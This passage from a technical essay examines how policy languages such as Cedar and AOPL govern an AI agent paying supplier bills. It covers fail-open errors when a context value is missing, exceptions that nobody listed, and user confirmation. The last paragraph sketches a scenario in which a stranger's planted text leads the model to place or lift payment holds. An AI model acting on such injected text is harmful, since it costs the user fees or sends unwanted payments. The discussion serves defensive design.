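If the request contains `onHold`, both policies prevent payments to a supplier on hold. If `onHold` is missing, reading it causes an error, and Cedar ignores any policy that produces an error. Ignoring A removes the prohibition, so a separate permit policy can let the payment through. If Cedar ignores B, it refuses the payment unless another policy permits it.

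A company that wants a prohibition to survive missing data can test for the value first:

```
forbid (principal, action == Action::"send_payment", resource)
unless { context has onHold && !context.onHold };
```

This forbids every payment unless the request specifies that the supplier isn't on hold. A Cedar schema can also make `onHold` a required value, which catches the omission if the application validates requests against the schema. Either way, the application must get the value from the billing service, not from the agent.

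### Exceptions that nobody listed

All of these methods can handle a hold because someone anticipated holds. Suppose the user moved out in February, and Northwind has sent them the new tenant's March bill. The bill is genuine and under $500, and no hold exists. The user wouldn't want to pay it, but no rule covers moving house.

AOPL's word "normally" doesn't help here. It indicates that d1 may have exceptions, but only exceptions in the policy can override d1. A preference can't help either, because there is no second rule to rank above d1. The closed-world assumption now covers the list of exceptions as well as the list of holds, so an exception that nobody wrote down counts as nonexistent.

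An action that no rule covers is easier to handle. If the agent tries to request a refund and the policy has no rule about refunds, AOPL classifies the action as underspecified, and the server can refuse it or ask the user. AOPL does not flag the new tenant's bill this way, because d1 covers it and gives an ordinary permission.

A rule about moving house would fix this case but not others, such as a bill that the user's sister has already paid in cash. This difficulty closely resembles what AI researchers call the qualification problem, which is that nobody can list in advance every circumstance that might prevent an action from having its usual effect. The completeness check that Wang and colleagues propose has the same limit, because it can detect that a required policy is missing only if the list of requirements mentions that policy.

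The user could avoid relying on a default by confirming every payment, but the agent would then save them little work. A compromise is to permit payments that closely resemble earlier ones and ask the user to confirm the rest. For example, the server could require confirmation when the service address differs from the user's current one, or when a bill is much larger than last month's. These rules would flag the new tenant's bill if the user had updated their address, but not the bill that the sister paid.

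A language model might notice more, since it may have read the emails about the move. It seems reasonable to let the model place a hold on its own, as long as only the user can lift one. A stranger could trigger a hold by writing that Northwind's invoices are fraudulent, and the user might then pay a late fee. If the model could also lift holds, the stranger could restart payments that the user had stopped.
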